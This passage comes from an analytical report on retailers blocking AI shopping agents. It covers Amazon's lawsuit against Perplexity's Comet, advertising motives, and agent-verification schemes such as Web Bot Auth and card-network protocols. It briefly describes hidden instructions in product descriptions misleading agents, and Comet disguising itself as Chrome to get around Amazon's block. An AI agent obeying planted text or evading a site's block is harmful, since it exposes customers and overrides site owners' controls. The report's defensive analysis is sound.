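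Perplexity also attacked Amazon's motives. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reports that Perplexity called the legal threats "bullying" and said Amazon wanted to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling. In its appeal, Perplexity added that Amazon was promoting its own AI tools and wanted to "bombard" users with ads, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*. Even if all of that is true, it does not show that Comet was safe or answer the legal claim, since a company can enforce its rights for selfish reasons.

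### Is the customer's permission enough?

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law from 1986, and its California counterpart, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff suing under the federal law must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, either without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information from it. The plaintiff must also show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

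None of these requirements depends on the agent being dangerous. Amazon argued that its investigation costs counted as a loss, and a company could easily spend $5,000 investigating an agent that turned out to be harmless. A site owner could therefore win even if the agent was perfectly secure, and could lose against a dangerous agent whose visit it had authorised.

The difficult question was whose authorisation counts when a customer permits access but the site forbids it. Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures had entered Facebook with users' permission, but the court held that its access was unauthorised after Facebook had blocked it and sent a letter demanding that it stop. Amazon had taken the same two steps against Comet before suing.

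Judge Maxine Chesney agreed with Amazon on 9 March 2026. According to CyberScoop, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon". In her view, the customer's permission was not enough. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from sending AI agents into Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to delete the password-protected customer data the agents had collected. Perplexity had asked her to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond in case the order proved wrong, but she required none, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts*.

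MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026) describes the injunction as covering only the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Even Amazon's best result in court therefore did not support keeping agents away from public product pages.

### Why the order is no longer in force

Chesney delayed her order for seven days so that Perplexity could appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The appeals court put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

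Several organisations supported Perplexity on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, filed a joint brief with Mozilla and others. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned that Amazon's reading of the law would also threaten tools that journalists and researchers use to study online platforms, because those tools often rely on access that users have volunteered. At the hearing on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the order (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

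On 4 August, the three judges, Milan Smith, Eric Tung and John Hinderaker (SCC Online, 2026), cancelled the injunction and sent the case back to Chesney. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), no federal appeals court had applied the anti-hacking law to AI agents before.

The judges decided the case on the word "access". The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which they took to mean a person or a company. Comet's assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it could not access anything itself, and the customer was the one using it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, explains that this defeated the whole federal claim, because Perplexity did not need authorisation for something it had not done. The California law also covers someone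 who causes access, but the judges reached the same result.

The judges also applied the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because the same act also creates criminal offences. They were concerned that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to prosecution for using an agent.

ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the appeals court considered who had accessed Amazon's computers rather than whether Perplexity had authorisation, the question Chesney had answered. *Power Ventures* is still good law, so the customer's permission may again not be enough if a court finds that an AI company itself accessed the computers.

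Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, calling Comet "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no court seems to have restored the injunction requiring Perplexity to keep Comet off Amazon.

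The lawsuit continues. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the judges had limited their ruling to the evidence before them on how Comet works. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, observes that Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law. To win a contract claim, Amazon would have to prove that someone broke its terms, which would not establish that Comet put customers at risk.

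### What the judges found about security

Chesney's finding that Comet obtained private account information partly supports Amazon's privacy complaint, but it is not evidence of theft, because she also found that the users had given permission. She accepted that Amazon would suffer irreparable harm without an order. The part of her reasoning that MLex quotes concerns what Perplexity had made clear it would do if she refused one. McCarthy calls her conclusions on this and the other remaining factors "thin and largely circular". If the harm was only that Comet would keep entering accounts without Amazon's permission, she did not need to assess how likely criminals were to hijack Comet.

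The appeals judges reached the opposite conclusion about harm, again without saying that Comet was safe. They held that the harm Amazon might suffer did not justify an injunction, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Smith wrote that an order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as MediaPost quotes the opinion. This counts slightly against Amazon, because judges who saw an urgent danger to millions of shoppers would probably have mentioned it when considering the public interest. But they also reasoned that the public gains nothing from banning conduct that is probably lawful, so their view of the public interest depended partly on how they read "access".

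Both rulings were also provisional. Chesney decided that Amazon would probably win, and the Ninth Circuit decided that Amazon probably would not win on these claims. Neither court heard trial testimony from security experts about how often attacks on Comet succeed, and a later judgment could rest on much fuller evidence.

Amazon made its best security argument in its request for a rehearing, where it wrote that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents (quoted in MLex, 2026). That is a reasonable case for letting shops decide whether to allow agents, but it does not depend on how dangerous the agent is, and neither does Amazon's later demand that Meta respect its refusal.

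### Would the ruling protect Muse?

Amazon blocked Muse ten days after the Ninth Circuit turned down its request, and there is no report that it has sued Meta. Amazon did not need a court's permission to block Muse. The August ruling ended an order against Perplexity but did not require Amazon to let any agent in. Anti-hacking law would matter more if Meta changed Muse to get around the block, as Amazon says Perplexity did with Comet.

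Meta could then argue that Muse, like Comet, is a tool and that the customer is the one using Amazon. But Meta would find this harder to argue, because Muse runs in Meta's cloud. McCarthy stresses that the judges saw Comet's users as entering Amazon "through their own computers", which is not true of Muse's users.

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises two older cases in comments on McCarthy's post, and they favour different sides. In the first, customers of the cable company Cablevision recorded programmes on equipment the company ran, and the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. That would help Meta, although the case was about copyright. In the second, Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. RMG also relayed some of the brokers' requests through its own network addresses, which is closer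 to what Meta's cloud does. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at how much an AI company does for its users, and thinks a company that does too much could become the one that legally "accesses" the site. If that happened to Meta, *Power Ventures*, a case it won when it was still called Facebook, would become a precedent against it.

Amazon could also rely on its contract with the customer. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service for users. The message Amazon showed to Muse's users in September relied on those terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could also sue customers for sending an agent to a site whose terms they had never read.

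## What commercial interests did retailers have in blocking agents?

Amazon's terms may give it the right to turn agents away, and its reasons for doing so may include both security and money. A large online shop earns more from a visit than its profit on what the customer came to buy, and much of the extra income depends on a person looking at the page.

### What a shop earns while people browse

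Shopping agents can reduce a marketplace's advertising income even when the marketplace still gets its share of the sale. When a customer searches for windscreen wipers, the first few results may be adverts, for which sellers bid and usually pay by the click. An agent told to find the cheapest set that fits the car can skip the results marked "sponsored". If it instead opens them all to compare, the sellers pay for clicks that were unlikely to persuade anyone, and they will probably bid less next time.

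A high position on the page may also influence agents less than it influences people. Bain's *Agentic AI in Retail* mentions research from Columbia and Yale in which agents gave heavy weight to average ratings and the number of reviews. A new wiper seller can't honestly buy 4,000 reviews the way it can buy a place at the top of the results.

Retailers also stood to lose impulse purchases. A person who came for wipers may add screenwash and a phone holder. Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* observes that a shop presumably can't upsell to a customer who never sees the offer. The agent sees it but has no reason to buy on impulse.

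Marketplaces also record what people search for, open and abandon, and use these records to rank and recommend products. Practical Ecommerce argues that marketplaces lose this data when an outside agent compares products elsewhere, because they then see only the purchase. This is only partly true of Muse, which searches on the shop's own pages and leaves a record there. But that record shows Muse's behavior rather than the customer's, so if a customer turns down three sets of wipers in Meta's chat window, only Meta can learn why.

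Retailers' largest long-term loss may be customer loyalty. Bain expects customers to care less about which retailer they use and more about the result, and warns that agents could fill one basket from several shops. The customer might not notice which shop supplied each item. Amazon is unusually exposed to this change. It takes nearly 40% of US online spending, and 90% of its shoppers begin their searches on its own site, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI’s ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). Scot Wingo, whose company helps retailers sell through AI agents, told the publication that Amazon "doesn't want to just be the back end of the internet".

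### How much advertising Amazon could lose

Amazon sold $19.64 billion of advertising between July and September 2026, 11% more than a year earlier. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%*, puts the total for the 12 months to September at $78.0 billion.

Amazon's stores depend on advertising more than its 9.7% share of the company's net sales in the quarter suggests. Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $8.7 billion in North America and $1.6 billion abroad, in the two segments that contain its stores. Advertising revenue was nearly twice the combined $10.3 billion. Amazon does not publish its profit on adverts, but if it kept more than about 52 cents of each advertising dollar as operating profit, the rest of those two segments lost money overall.

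Some of Amazon's advertising income would continue even if agents did all the shopping, because Amazon also sells adverts on Prime Video and on other companies' sites. Amazon does not say how much comes from sponsored listings in its own store. Bain estimates that about 65% of spending on advertising sold by retailers in the United States and Europe goes to the retailers' own sites. If Amazon matched that average, around $50.7 billion a year would depend on people browsing its store.

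If agents placed 0.4% of Amazon's orders, the worldwide share ifeng reported, and ignored every advert, Amazon would lose about $200 million a year, or 0.25% of its advertising revenue. At 10% of orders, it would lose about $5 billion. These rough estimates assume that every order brings in the same advertising income and that sellers don't move their budgets to other kinds of advert.

Agents had cost Amazon very little by the autumn, so the commercial case for the block, like the security case, rested on predictions of harm. Amazon's advertising growth did slow sharply, from 26% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, excluding currency effects, but the company mainly blamed the move of its Prime Day sale to June. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, reports that its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that outside agents were not the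 cause. That is easy to believe, since Muse could use Amazon for only 12 of the quarter's 92 days.

Amazon also loses little from a block if the disappointed customer opens its app and orders the wipers by hand, because the customer then sees the adverts. Goswami predicted that retailers like Amazon would want to keep control of "human eyeballs", since they can sell shoppers' attention to advertisers and tempt shoppers to buy more. Amazon also cited the burden on its advertising system in its case against Perplexity.

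### Amazon's own agents

Amazon wants customers to shop with its own agent rather than another company's. During 2026 it merged Rufus, the shopping assistant on its site, and Alexa+, its general assistant, into Alexa for Shopping. PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* explains that the combined assistant can compare products, show price histories and buy automatically through Auto-Buy. By October it could also change delivery instructions, answer questions about refunds and pause regular deliveries.

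More than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in a year, and those in the United States spent 50% more per order than other customers, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). This doesn't show that the assistant persuades people to spend more, because people may be more likely to use it for expensive orders. Someone choosing a $900 television has more questions than someone reordering batteries. Even so, an Amazon executive who believes the 50% figure has a reason to prefer Alexa to Muse.

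The company can also show adverts in its own assistant. Bain notes that Amazon was already showing sponsored products in Rufus chats, while OpenAI was testing adverts in ChatGPT with retailers such as Target. If shoppers move to an outside assistant run by a company with experience selling adverts, such as Meta, some of the advertising money may follow them.

Bain says consumers trust retailers' own agents three times as much as outside ones to complete a purchase, and urges retailers to build good assistants before that gap closes. A retailer's assistant can also draw on customer records and loyalty schemes, according to Customer Experience Dive. Blocking outside agents would give Amazon more time to use these advantages.

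Amazon also has a shopping agent, Buy for Me, which it began testing in 2025. The agent shows Amazon's customers products that Amazon doesn't sell and, at a customer's request, buys them from the other retailer's site. Some small retailers found their goods in Amazon's search results and objected that Amazon hadn't asked them first. The Information reports that some suspected Amazon of using bots or scrapers to collect their listings, and that shoppers sometimes saw out-of-date product information. Amazon replied that retailers could opt out at any time and that the feature was an experiment to help sellers find new customers.

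These complaints are close to Amazon's own complaints about outside agents. Neely (2026), in *Agentic commerce defaults*, accuses Amazon of a double standard, because a shop has to notice Buy for Me and then email Amazon to opt out. Neely is a consultant giving an opinion, and Amazon has a reasonable defence. It says outside agents should respect a business's decision about taking part, and it offers to do the same when a small shop opts out, whereas Meta refused when Amazon asked to be left out of Muse.

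That defence applies only after a shop objects. Amazon assumes a small shop consents to Buy for Me until it complains, yet treats outside agents at its own store as "unauthorised" until it approves them. If entering a shop without permission is unsafe or improper, the same should be true of Buy for Me. However, the reported complaints about Buy for Me concern consent and accuracy, and none involves a stolen account.

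### What Amazon and Yelp want in return

Jassy has never ruled out working with outside agents. In October 2025, when Amazon was already blocking agents from scraping its site, he said the company was talking to agent developers and expected to "find ways" to work with them (Modern Retail, *Amazon CEO expects to ‘find ways’ to partner*, 2025). In February 2026, he added the condition that the two sides needed a better experience for customers and "a value exchange that makes sense for both parties" (Retail Brew, 2026).

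He did not say what terms Amazon would accept. It might want a fee, a share of the agent's advertising income, data about what the customer asked for, or a promise to show sponsored products. These are all commercial terms, but he raised the issue of terms alongside a complaint that outside agents get many prices and product details wrong. A retailer could sincerely want both problems fixed.

In February, Jassy also criticised outside agents because they "don't have any of your shopping history". In September, Amazon objected that Muse could open customers' purchase histories. In October, Jassy argued that Alexa for Shopping had an advantage because it already knew a customer's history, address and payment details. These positions are consistent if Amazon thinks that only agents it has approved should see the data, as it may. But they show that a purchase history is a commercial asset to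 Amazon as well as a customer's private information, so keeping Muse out of it protects both the company's advantage and the customer's privacy.

On the October earnings call, Jassy said he still expected to work with outside agents, but that Alexa for Shopping would be the "primary shopping agent" on Amazon. He said few customers were using outside agents because the experience was "still not great". If he was right, those agents posed little threat to Amazon that season. He said this a month after Amazon had made shopping there with Muse considerably worse.

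Yelp, a review site rather than a retailer, was more direct about its commercial interest. It told TechCrunch that agents need a paid licence for its data. The rule is about the value of what Yelp publishes, and Yelp didn't claim any other purpose. A licence can include safety conditions, but paying for reviews doesn't make an agent better at resisting planted instructions.

### The companies that let agents in

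PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that by October retailers differed on how much access to allow agents, while shoppers pressed for access. Herrera names Walmart, Best Buy and Shopify as partners that welcomed Muse. Sephora and Gap also partnered with Meta. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would work with hesitant companies on terms that suited them.

An audit in August listed Gap as a retailer whose site agents could browse but not buy from, and by October Gap was a Meta partner. The audit can't have measured what Muse was allowed to do, because Muse did not launch until September. Gap may have dropped its ban on purchases by agents, or kept it and made an exception for Meta. Either would fit both reports.

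Walmart has much the same reasons as Amazon to refuse shopping agents, yet it works with Meta, OpenAI and Google. It has its own assistant, Sparky, and a profitable advertising business. In *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses*, Sunil (2026) treats the two companies as facing the same danger.

Walmart's smaller share of online shopping may explain the difference. A customer who starts at Amazon may never look at Walmart, but an agent comparing prices might. Walmart could lose some advertising income and still gain overall if agents bring it Amazon's customers. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an e-commerce analyst, told Modern Retail that there was "no benefit" for a platform like Amazon in taking part.

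Shopify's incentives are different because it earns its money mainly from the merchants whose stores it runs. It benefits when an agent brings them orders, even if the agent looks at no adverts. But it doesn't welcome every agent, and had earlier added a rule against "buy-for-me" agents to merchants' sites. Not every merchant chose to sell through agents, either. Neely reports that days after Amazon blocked Muse, Google told Shopify merchants that their eligible products were automatically available for checkout in Gemini. Merchants who wanted the sale to happen on their own sites had to switch the feature off.

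The table compares the terms on which outside agents get in.

| Company | Outside agents admitted | Condition for entry |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently none that shop for customers | Amazon's agreement, on terms it has not published |
| eBay | Search and some navigation, subject to limits | Prior approval for agents that place orders without human review |
| Target | ChatGPT and Gemini | A partnership; Target has blocked some other agents' browsing |
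| Walmart | Muse and other partners' agents | Walmart's own rules |
| Best Buy | Muse | A partnership; its terms disclaim responsibility for agents' errors |
| Shopify's merchants | Muse and approved checkouts | Approval by Shopify, and in some cases no action by the merchant |
| Yelp (review site, not a retailer) | Agents whose developers pay | A data licence |

Partnership agreements can set commercial terms as well as permit access. Bain advises retailers to negotiate for ownership of customer data or the use of their own checkout. It notes that Best Buy lets its product data appear on AI platforms but keeps services such as Geek Squad protection for its own site. A partner's agent can also be easier to identify, so some of these agreements may reduce fraud.

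### Would security alone explain the blocks?

If security were the only motive, a retailer should publish its safety requirements for agents, apply them to its own agents and admit any outside agent that meets them.

Amazon publishes one relevant condition, that agents must identify themselves. This supports the security explanation, although identification also makes agents easier to block. Meeting the condition does not guarantee access, because Amazon claims a separate right to refuse agents. It has not announced any standard for handling passwords or resisting prompt injection that would restore Muse's access.

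Amazon's treatment of its own agents is hard to defend, though less so than Neely suggests. Amazon can inspect Alexa's code and correct its mistakes, but it can't do either with Muse, so Muse poses a greater risk to it. Buy for Me is harder to excuse because it is an outside agent to the shops it visits, and they can't inspect it.

Amazon apparently blocked Muse at the search page, and the extent of that block is perhaps the best clue to its motives. Most of the dangers to customers begin at sign-in, but an agent that only reads public product pages can still skip the adverts and compare Amazon's prices with another shop's. Advertising is therefore a better reason than security for blocking an agent at the search page.

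eBay's record points the other way. It permits search and some navigation, where adverts and upselling do their work, and reserves its written ban for orders that no person has reviewed. Practical Ecommerce reports that eBay presented the rule, introduced earlier in 2026, as a safeguard against auction manipulation, fraud and mistaken orders. So eBay did give fraud as a reason for its rule, even though its spokesperson spoke in November about scraping and AI training. An automated bidder could do obvious damage in an auction, and the rule is aimed at that kind of harm. It also leaves room for agents that eBay approves, which would let eBay charge for approval, but there is no report that it does.

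Banks have no sponsored listings to protect, yet JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab also shut agents out of customers' accounts and cited security. Banks have their own commercial reasons to control access, but their decisions make it harder to dismiss retailers' concern about agents signing in to customers' accounts as an excuse to protect advertising sales.

### Would payment or rivalry explain them?

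If retailers' motives were purely commercial, they would give access to developers that pay, or at least to those that don't compete with them. Yelp fits the prediction about payment almost exactly. Target and Walmart fit a looser version, in which the developer brings the retailer customers under a negotiated deal instead of paying a licence fee.

Competition is a fairly plausible motive for Amazon, since any agent that shops for people competes with Alexa for Shopping. Amazon does not seem to have been concerned only with Meta, because users of other developers' agents also had trouble on the site. One of those agents, Instinct, comes from a startup that could hardly threaten Amazon on its own.

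Companies that pay Amazon for cloud computing can evidently still have their shopping agents blocked from its store. In the same results announcement, Amazon listed Meta and OpenAI among the customers that had recently signed new agreements with Amazon Web Services. Amazon also resells OpenAI's models, but it kept both companies' agents out of the store.

Amazon may have refused agents to protect its advertising income, and Walmart may have welcomed them in the hope of winning customers from Amazon. Both accounts are plausible, but because commercial interests can explain either decision equally well, neither decision gives the commercial explanation much support. The evidence would be stronger if retailers' decisions followed a measure chosen in advance, such as market share or dependence on advertising. Amazon and Walmart are only two cases, and no reason is on record for several of the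 other retailers that restricted agents.

Amazon's advertising losses were also tiny when it acted. This is only slight evidence against a purely commercial motive, because a company with $78 billion of advertising revenue might well act before customers get used to shopping through agents.

The evidence suggests that Amazon had both security and commercial motives, and that the commercial one better explains why its block extended beyond customers' accounts. eBay's ban on unreviewed orders looks more like an attempt to prevent errors and abuse, although its trouble with Muse's browsing remains unexplained. Yelp wanted to be paid. The similar error messages that agents' users saw on these sites don't show that the companies shared a motive.

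A retailer with a commercial interest in blocking agents can still be right about the risks. A hidden instruction in a product description can mislead Muse whether or not Amazon sells the advert above it. Meta has a commercial interest too, because it gains if retailers regard Muse as safe, and Zuckerberg says shopping is the agent's most common use. Amazon's interest does affect how far to trust its claims about things outsiders can't check, such as how much danger it sees in its own logs. It gives Amazon a reason to exaggerate the danger, and to prefer a complete block when a narrower one would protect customers equally well.

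Jassy still expects Amazon to reach an agreement with an outside agent, and the terms would be better evidence of Amazon's motives than the block is. If Amazon admitted an agent with Muse's access and weaknesses in return for a share of the revenue, its security complaints would look much less important. They would look much more serious if Amazon demanded new limits on what the agent could open and buy, and offered Meta the same terms.

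## Could retailers have reduced the risks without blocking agents?

Retailers had several narrower options than a block. They could verify an agent's identity, restrict what it could open after sign-in, or require the customer to confirm an order. Some of these measures worked by Black Friday 2026, but those that needed developers, card companies and retailers to adopt the same rules were mostly drafts or pilots.

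Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* lists three things a merchant has to establish before accepting an agent's order: that the agent is recognised, that it acts for a particular customer, and that the customer gave it valid instructions to buy. Most available schemes verify only some of these things.

### Proving which agent is visiting

Web Bot Auth is a way for automated visitors to sign their requests. Meunier and Major (2026) describe it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. An agent's developer creates a private key, which makes signatures, and a matching public key, which can only check them. The developer keeps the private key and publishes the public key at a web address it controls. Each request carries a signature, its expiry time, a list of what it covers, and the address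 of the public key. The shop fetches the key on the first visit and stores it for later ones.

That web address then serves as the agent's identity, and a shop can allow, slow down or refuse the agent's requests. Anyone can copy the text that identifies an agent in an ordinary request, as DataDome's test showed, but only the holder of the private key can make the signature. Signatures also don't depend on network addresses, so a shop could tell that a burst of sign-ins from Meta's cloud came from one agent with many users.

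The method has some technical weaknesses. If a signature covers only the shop's domain, anyone who intercepts it can reuse it on any page there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and they let developers tie a signature to a single page. If someone steals the private key, the developer can withdraw the public key, but shops may keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until their stored copies of the public key expire.

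Meunier and Major's text was still a working-group draft in September 2026, not a standard, but companies were already using earlier versions. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI published a guide in November asking sites to set their firewalls to recognise Web Bot Auth.

### What the card networks add

Even when an agent's signature is valid, the shop must still decide whether to trust the agent's developer. Card networks offer to do that vetting. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol for this purpose, and the protocol covers agents that Visa has approved. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the shop reconstructs the signed text from the request it received and tests the signature with the agent's public key. The protocol also adds signatures that help the shop recognise the customer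 and take payment.

Mastercard describes a registry of certified agents, which a retailer can check directly or through the company that filters its traffic. Mastercard's Agent Pay also gives the retailer data on what the customer wanted, including the basket, a transaction limit and how long the permission lasts. American Express cardholders can manage their linked agents in the company's app, according to Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*.

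A shop that relies on a network's list doesn't have to vet agents itself, but it gives the network a say in which agents can shop there. It would also have been following unfinished guidance. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, which covers all three networks, marks its network-specific details as subject to change.

### An order for wipers with signatures

The following order combines parts of several schemes. The shop and the agent are imaginary, and the wipers cost $38.

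1. The developer publishes the agent's public key on its website and applies to a card network, which vets the agent and adds it to a registry.
2. A customer asks for wipers. The agent opens the shop's search page and signs each request for one page only, with an expiry five minutes later.
3. The shop fetches the public key, checks the signature and finds the agent in the registry. Its rules let this agent search and fill a basket but not open past orders.
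4. The agent chooses a set, and the customer approves the basket and the $38 total with a fingerprint. The approval creates a signed record of the basket for the shop and a signed payment record for the card network, which issues a substitute card number.
5. The shop compares the record with the basket. If hidden text had made the agent add a $300 tool kit after the approval, the two would differ and the shop would refuse the order. Here they match, so the shop sends the wipers and keeps the record in case of a dispute.
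6. A month later, the shop notices that an update has made this agent order the wrong sizes. It refuses payments from that agent until the developer fixes the fault, and every other agent can still buy.

Google calls the signed records in step 4 "mandates". In its *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a closed mandate authorises one finished basket or one exact payment. An open mandate sets limits in advance, such as a budget, so that the agent can buy while the customer is away. With an open mandate, the shop can tell that the order fits the customer's limits, but not that the customer has seen the wipers. Mastercard and Google have developed a related record, Verifiable Intent. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, writes that this record would let merchants judge whether to ask for more confirmation.

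When agents don't sign their requests, a retailer loses the ability to set rules for each one. Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, has an experimental release that lets a site set request limits and permitted actions for each verified agent, or block all of them. A dishonest developer could return under a new web address after being blocked, but a retailer could refuse any agent that isn't listed in a registry.

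### Why a verified agent can still do harm

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature doesn't show whether an agent is benign or whether anyone authorised its request. An agent misled by hidden text on a page still sends requests with valid signatures.

Comparing the records in the example exposes the tool kit only because the agent added it after the customer's approval. If the hidden text had instead led the agent to choose an overpriced set of wipers at the start, the basket would have looked plausible, the customer would probably have approved it, and the shop would have found nothing wrong. The checks would also miss an honest misunderstanding of the kind common in Visa's benchmark.

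Certification helps somewhat more, since a network can set rules and remove agents that break them. Mastercard tells merchants "You can trust certified agents", but also that their own fraud protections remain active. Merchants are safer relying on those protections than on certification alone.

Identification is most useful after something goes wrong. A shop that knows which agent placed each order can compare agents' refund and fraud rates, evidence that was missing in 2026, and show a developer exactly what to fix. Identification does little to address Amazon's privacy complaint, because signed requests would let Amazon see that Muse was reading a customer's old orders but wouldn't prevent it.

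### Buying through an agreed checkout

A retailer can avoid many of the problems of agents signing in to customers' accounts by taking their orders through a separate channel. The agent then doesn't need the customer's password or to see the account pages, and the retailer decides what the channel offers. OpenAI and Stripe launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, and Google and Shopify followed with a commerce protocol in January 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *Selling to AI*.

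With an agreed checkout, the agent still chooses the product, so a marketplace seller could mislead it with text in a product description. That text reaches the model through the retailer's data feed as well as its web pages.

Retailers also have to build support for agent checkouts. OpenAI's *Key concepts* listed three parts that a merchant needed for Instant Checkout, starting with a regularly updated feed of products, prices and stock. *OpenAI's agentic commerce shift* (Josef, 2026) explains that by April 2026, OpenAI was moving from purchases inside the chat towards checkouts that merchants control. This gave retailers more control, but those that had hurried to build for the first version may have regretted it.

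Shopify's approach is closer to the way browser agents already work. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that from late September these agents could use tools built into the checkout page to update an order, and could place it only after the buyer confirmed. With these tools, the agent no longer has to guess what each button does.

### Limiting the account and the payment

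A limited token would most directly address Amazon's complaint about purchase histories, but common rules for such tokens were still in development. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for signing in, has a working group on how users can delegate actions to agents, and one of its vice-chairs is from Amazon.

A shop could act without waiting for that group. It could send a confirmation request to the customer's phone before anyone opened old orders, changed the delivery address or used a saved card for an order to a new address. Asking for the password again would be weaker, since an agent with a password vault could supply it. Shops with guest checkout could also let agents buy without an account, so there would be no order history to read.

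Unlike blocks and signatures, these measures work on agents the shop hasn't recognised. Requiring confirmation before a change of address stops human thieves and agents disguised as Chrome, as well as Muse. The drawback is some inconvenience to customers who shop by hand, especially in December, when many send presents to new addresses.

Payment controls were less advanced than some reports suggested. When OpenAI's Wallet launched on 13 November, customers had to approve every purchase. Wahba describes it as letting agents pay within limits set by the customer, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected spending limits, categories and time periods to come later.

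From the start, the Wallet let customers confirm a purchase by reviewing the items, the total and the card, then passing a check such as Face ID. This leaves a record of what the customer authorised, according to Newsroom America's report on OpenAI's announcement. The record could help an honest retailer in a dispute if the retailer can obtain it. But only Pro subscribers in the United States had the Wallet in November, so it covered few of the season's orders. Muse users already had to approve purchases through Stripe's Link.

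### The case for blocking in the meantime

A retailer could accept all of this and still point out that it had to get through Black Friday with the agents that existed. According to Amazon, Muse sent neither identifying text nor a signature. Arkose Labs found no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate.

In the earlier example, the shop had 4,000 honest agent orders and 1,000 abusive automated ones, and refusing them all cost $80,000 in lost profit. Suppose it accepts only signed orders and no abuser can get a signature. If half the honest agents sign, the shop loses $40,000 in profit on the rest. If only 2.3% sign, as Arkose's figure would suggest, it loses $78,160, just $1,840 less than if it refused every order. Arkose's data came mostly from outside retail, but the real share would have to be far higher to change the result much. In the same example, a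 second check on behaviour reduced the total loss to $22,000 and needed no cooperation from developers.

Retailers also had little time to prepare. Muse launched 80 days before Black Friday, and OpenAI published its guide for retailers only 14 days before. A retailer that changes its firewall or checkout in mid-November risks turning away ordinary customers on its busiest days. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asks sites to make sure they don't block agents by accident and asks for payment systems that recognise agents' purchases. Both require work from retailers and their suppliers. In September, Jarboe's *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (2026) reported tests by the company QAwerk in which checkouts, product data and refunds were not ready for agents.

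Adoption of AP2, a protocol for proving a customer's approval, was even further behind. Lumar's *AP2*, a page that tracks the protocol's use, listed adoption as "early pilots" in July, with a flat trend. Google had donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April to encourage wider use.

Even without a standard, retailers could limit payment attempts and confirm address changes. Visa, which sells the standard it has in mind, overstates the choice when it concludes that merchants without one must either block agents or accept serious risks. Its argument is also a stronger reason to block agents temporarily at sign-in or checkout than on product pages.

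### Disguise, and the shops that opened up

Blocking can also make developers less likely to identify their agents. An agent that signs its requests is easier to block, so a developer that expects to be blocked has a reason to make its agent look like Chrome instead. Meunier and Major let agents choose whether to sign and let sites treat signed requests however they like. If most large shops block signed requests, honest developers who sign will be at a disadvantage.

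The evidence for this effect is suggestive. Amazon says Perplexity quickly got around the restriction on Comet, but Comet had posed as Chrome before that, so the block can't have been the original reason for the disguise. Two days before Black Friday, Talk Commerce's *Will That New Agent Check Out or Be Blocked?* (2026) listed Crossmint's Menta, a free plugin that lets AI assistants complete purchases at stores including Amazon with the shopper's own card and accounts. The newsletter doesn't describe how well Menta works at Amazon or whether it disguises itself. Still, the listing shows that developers kept building ways into Amazon's store after the block on Muse.

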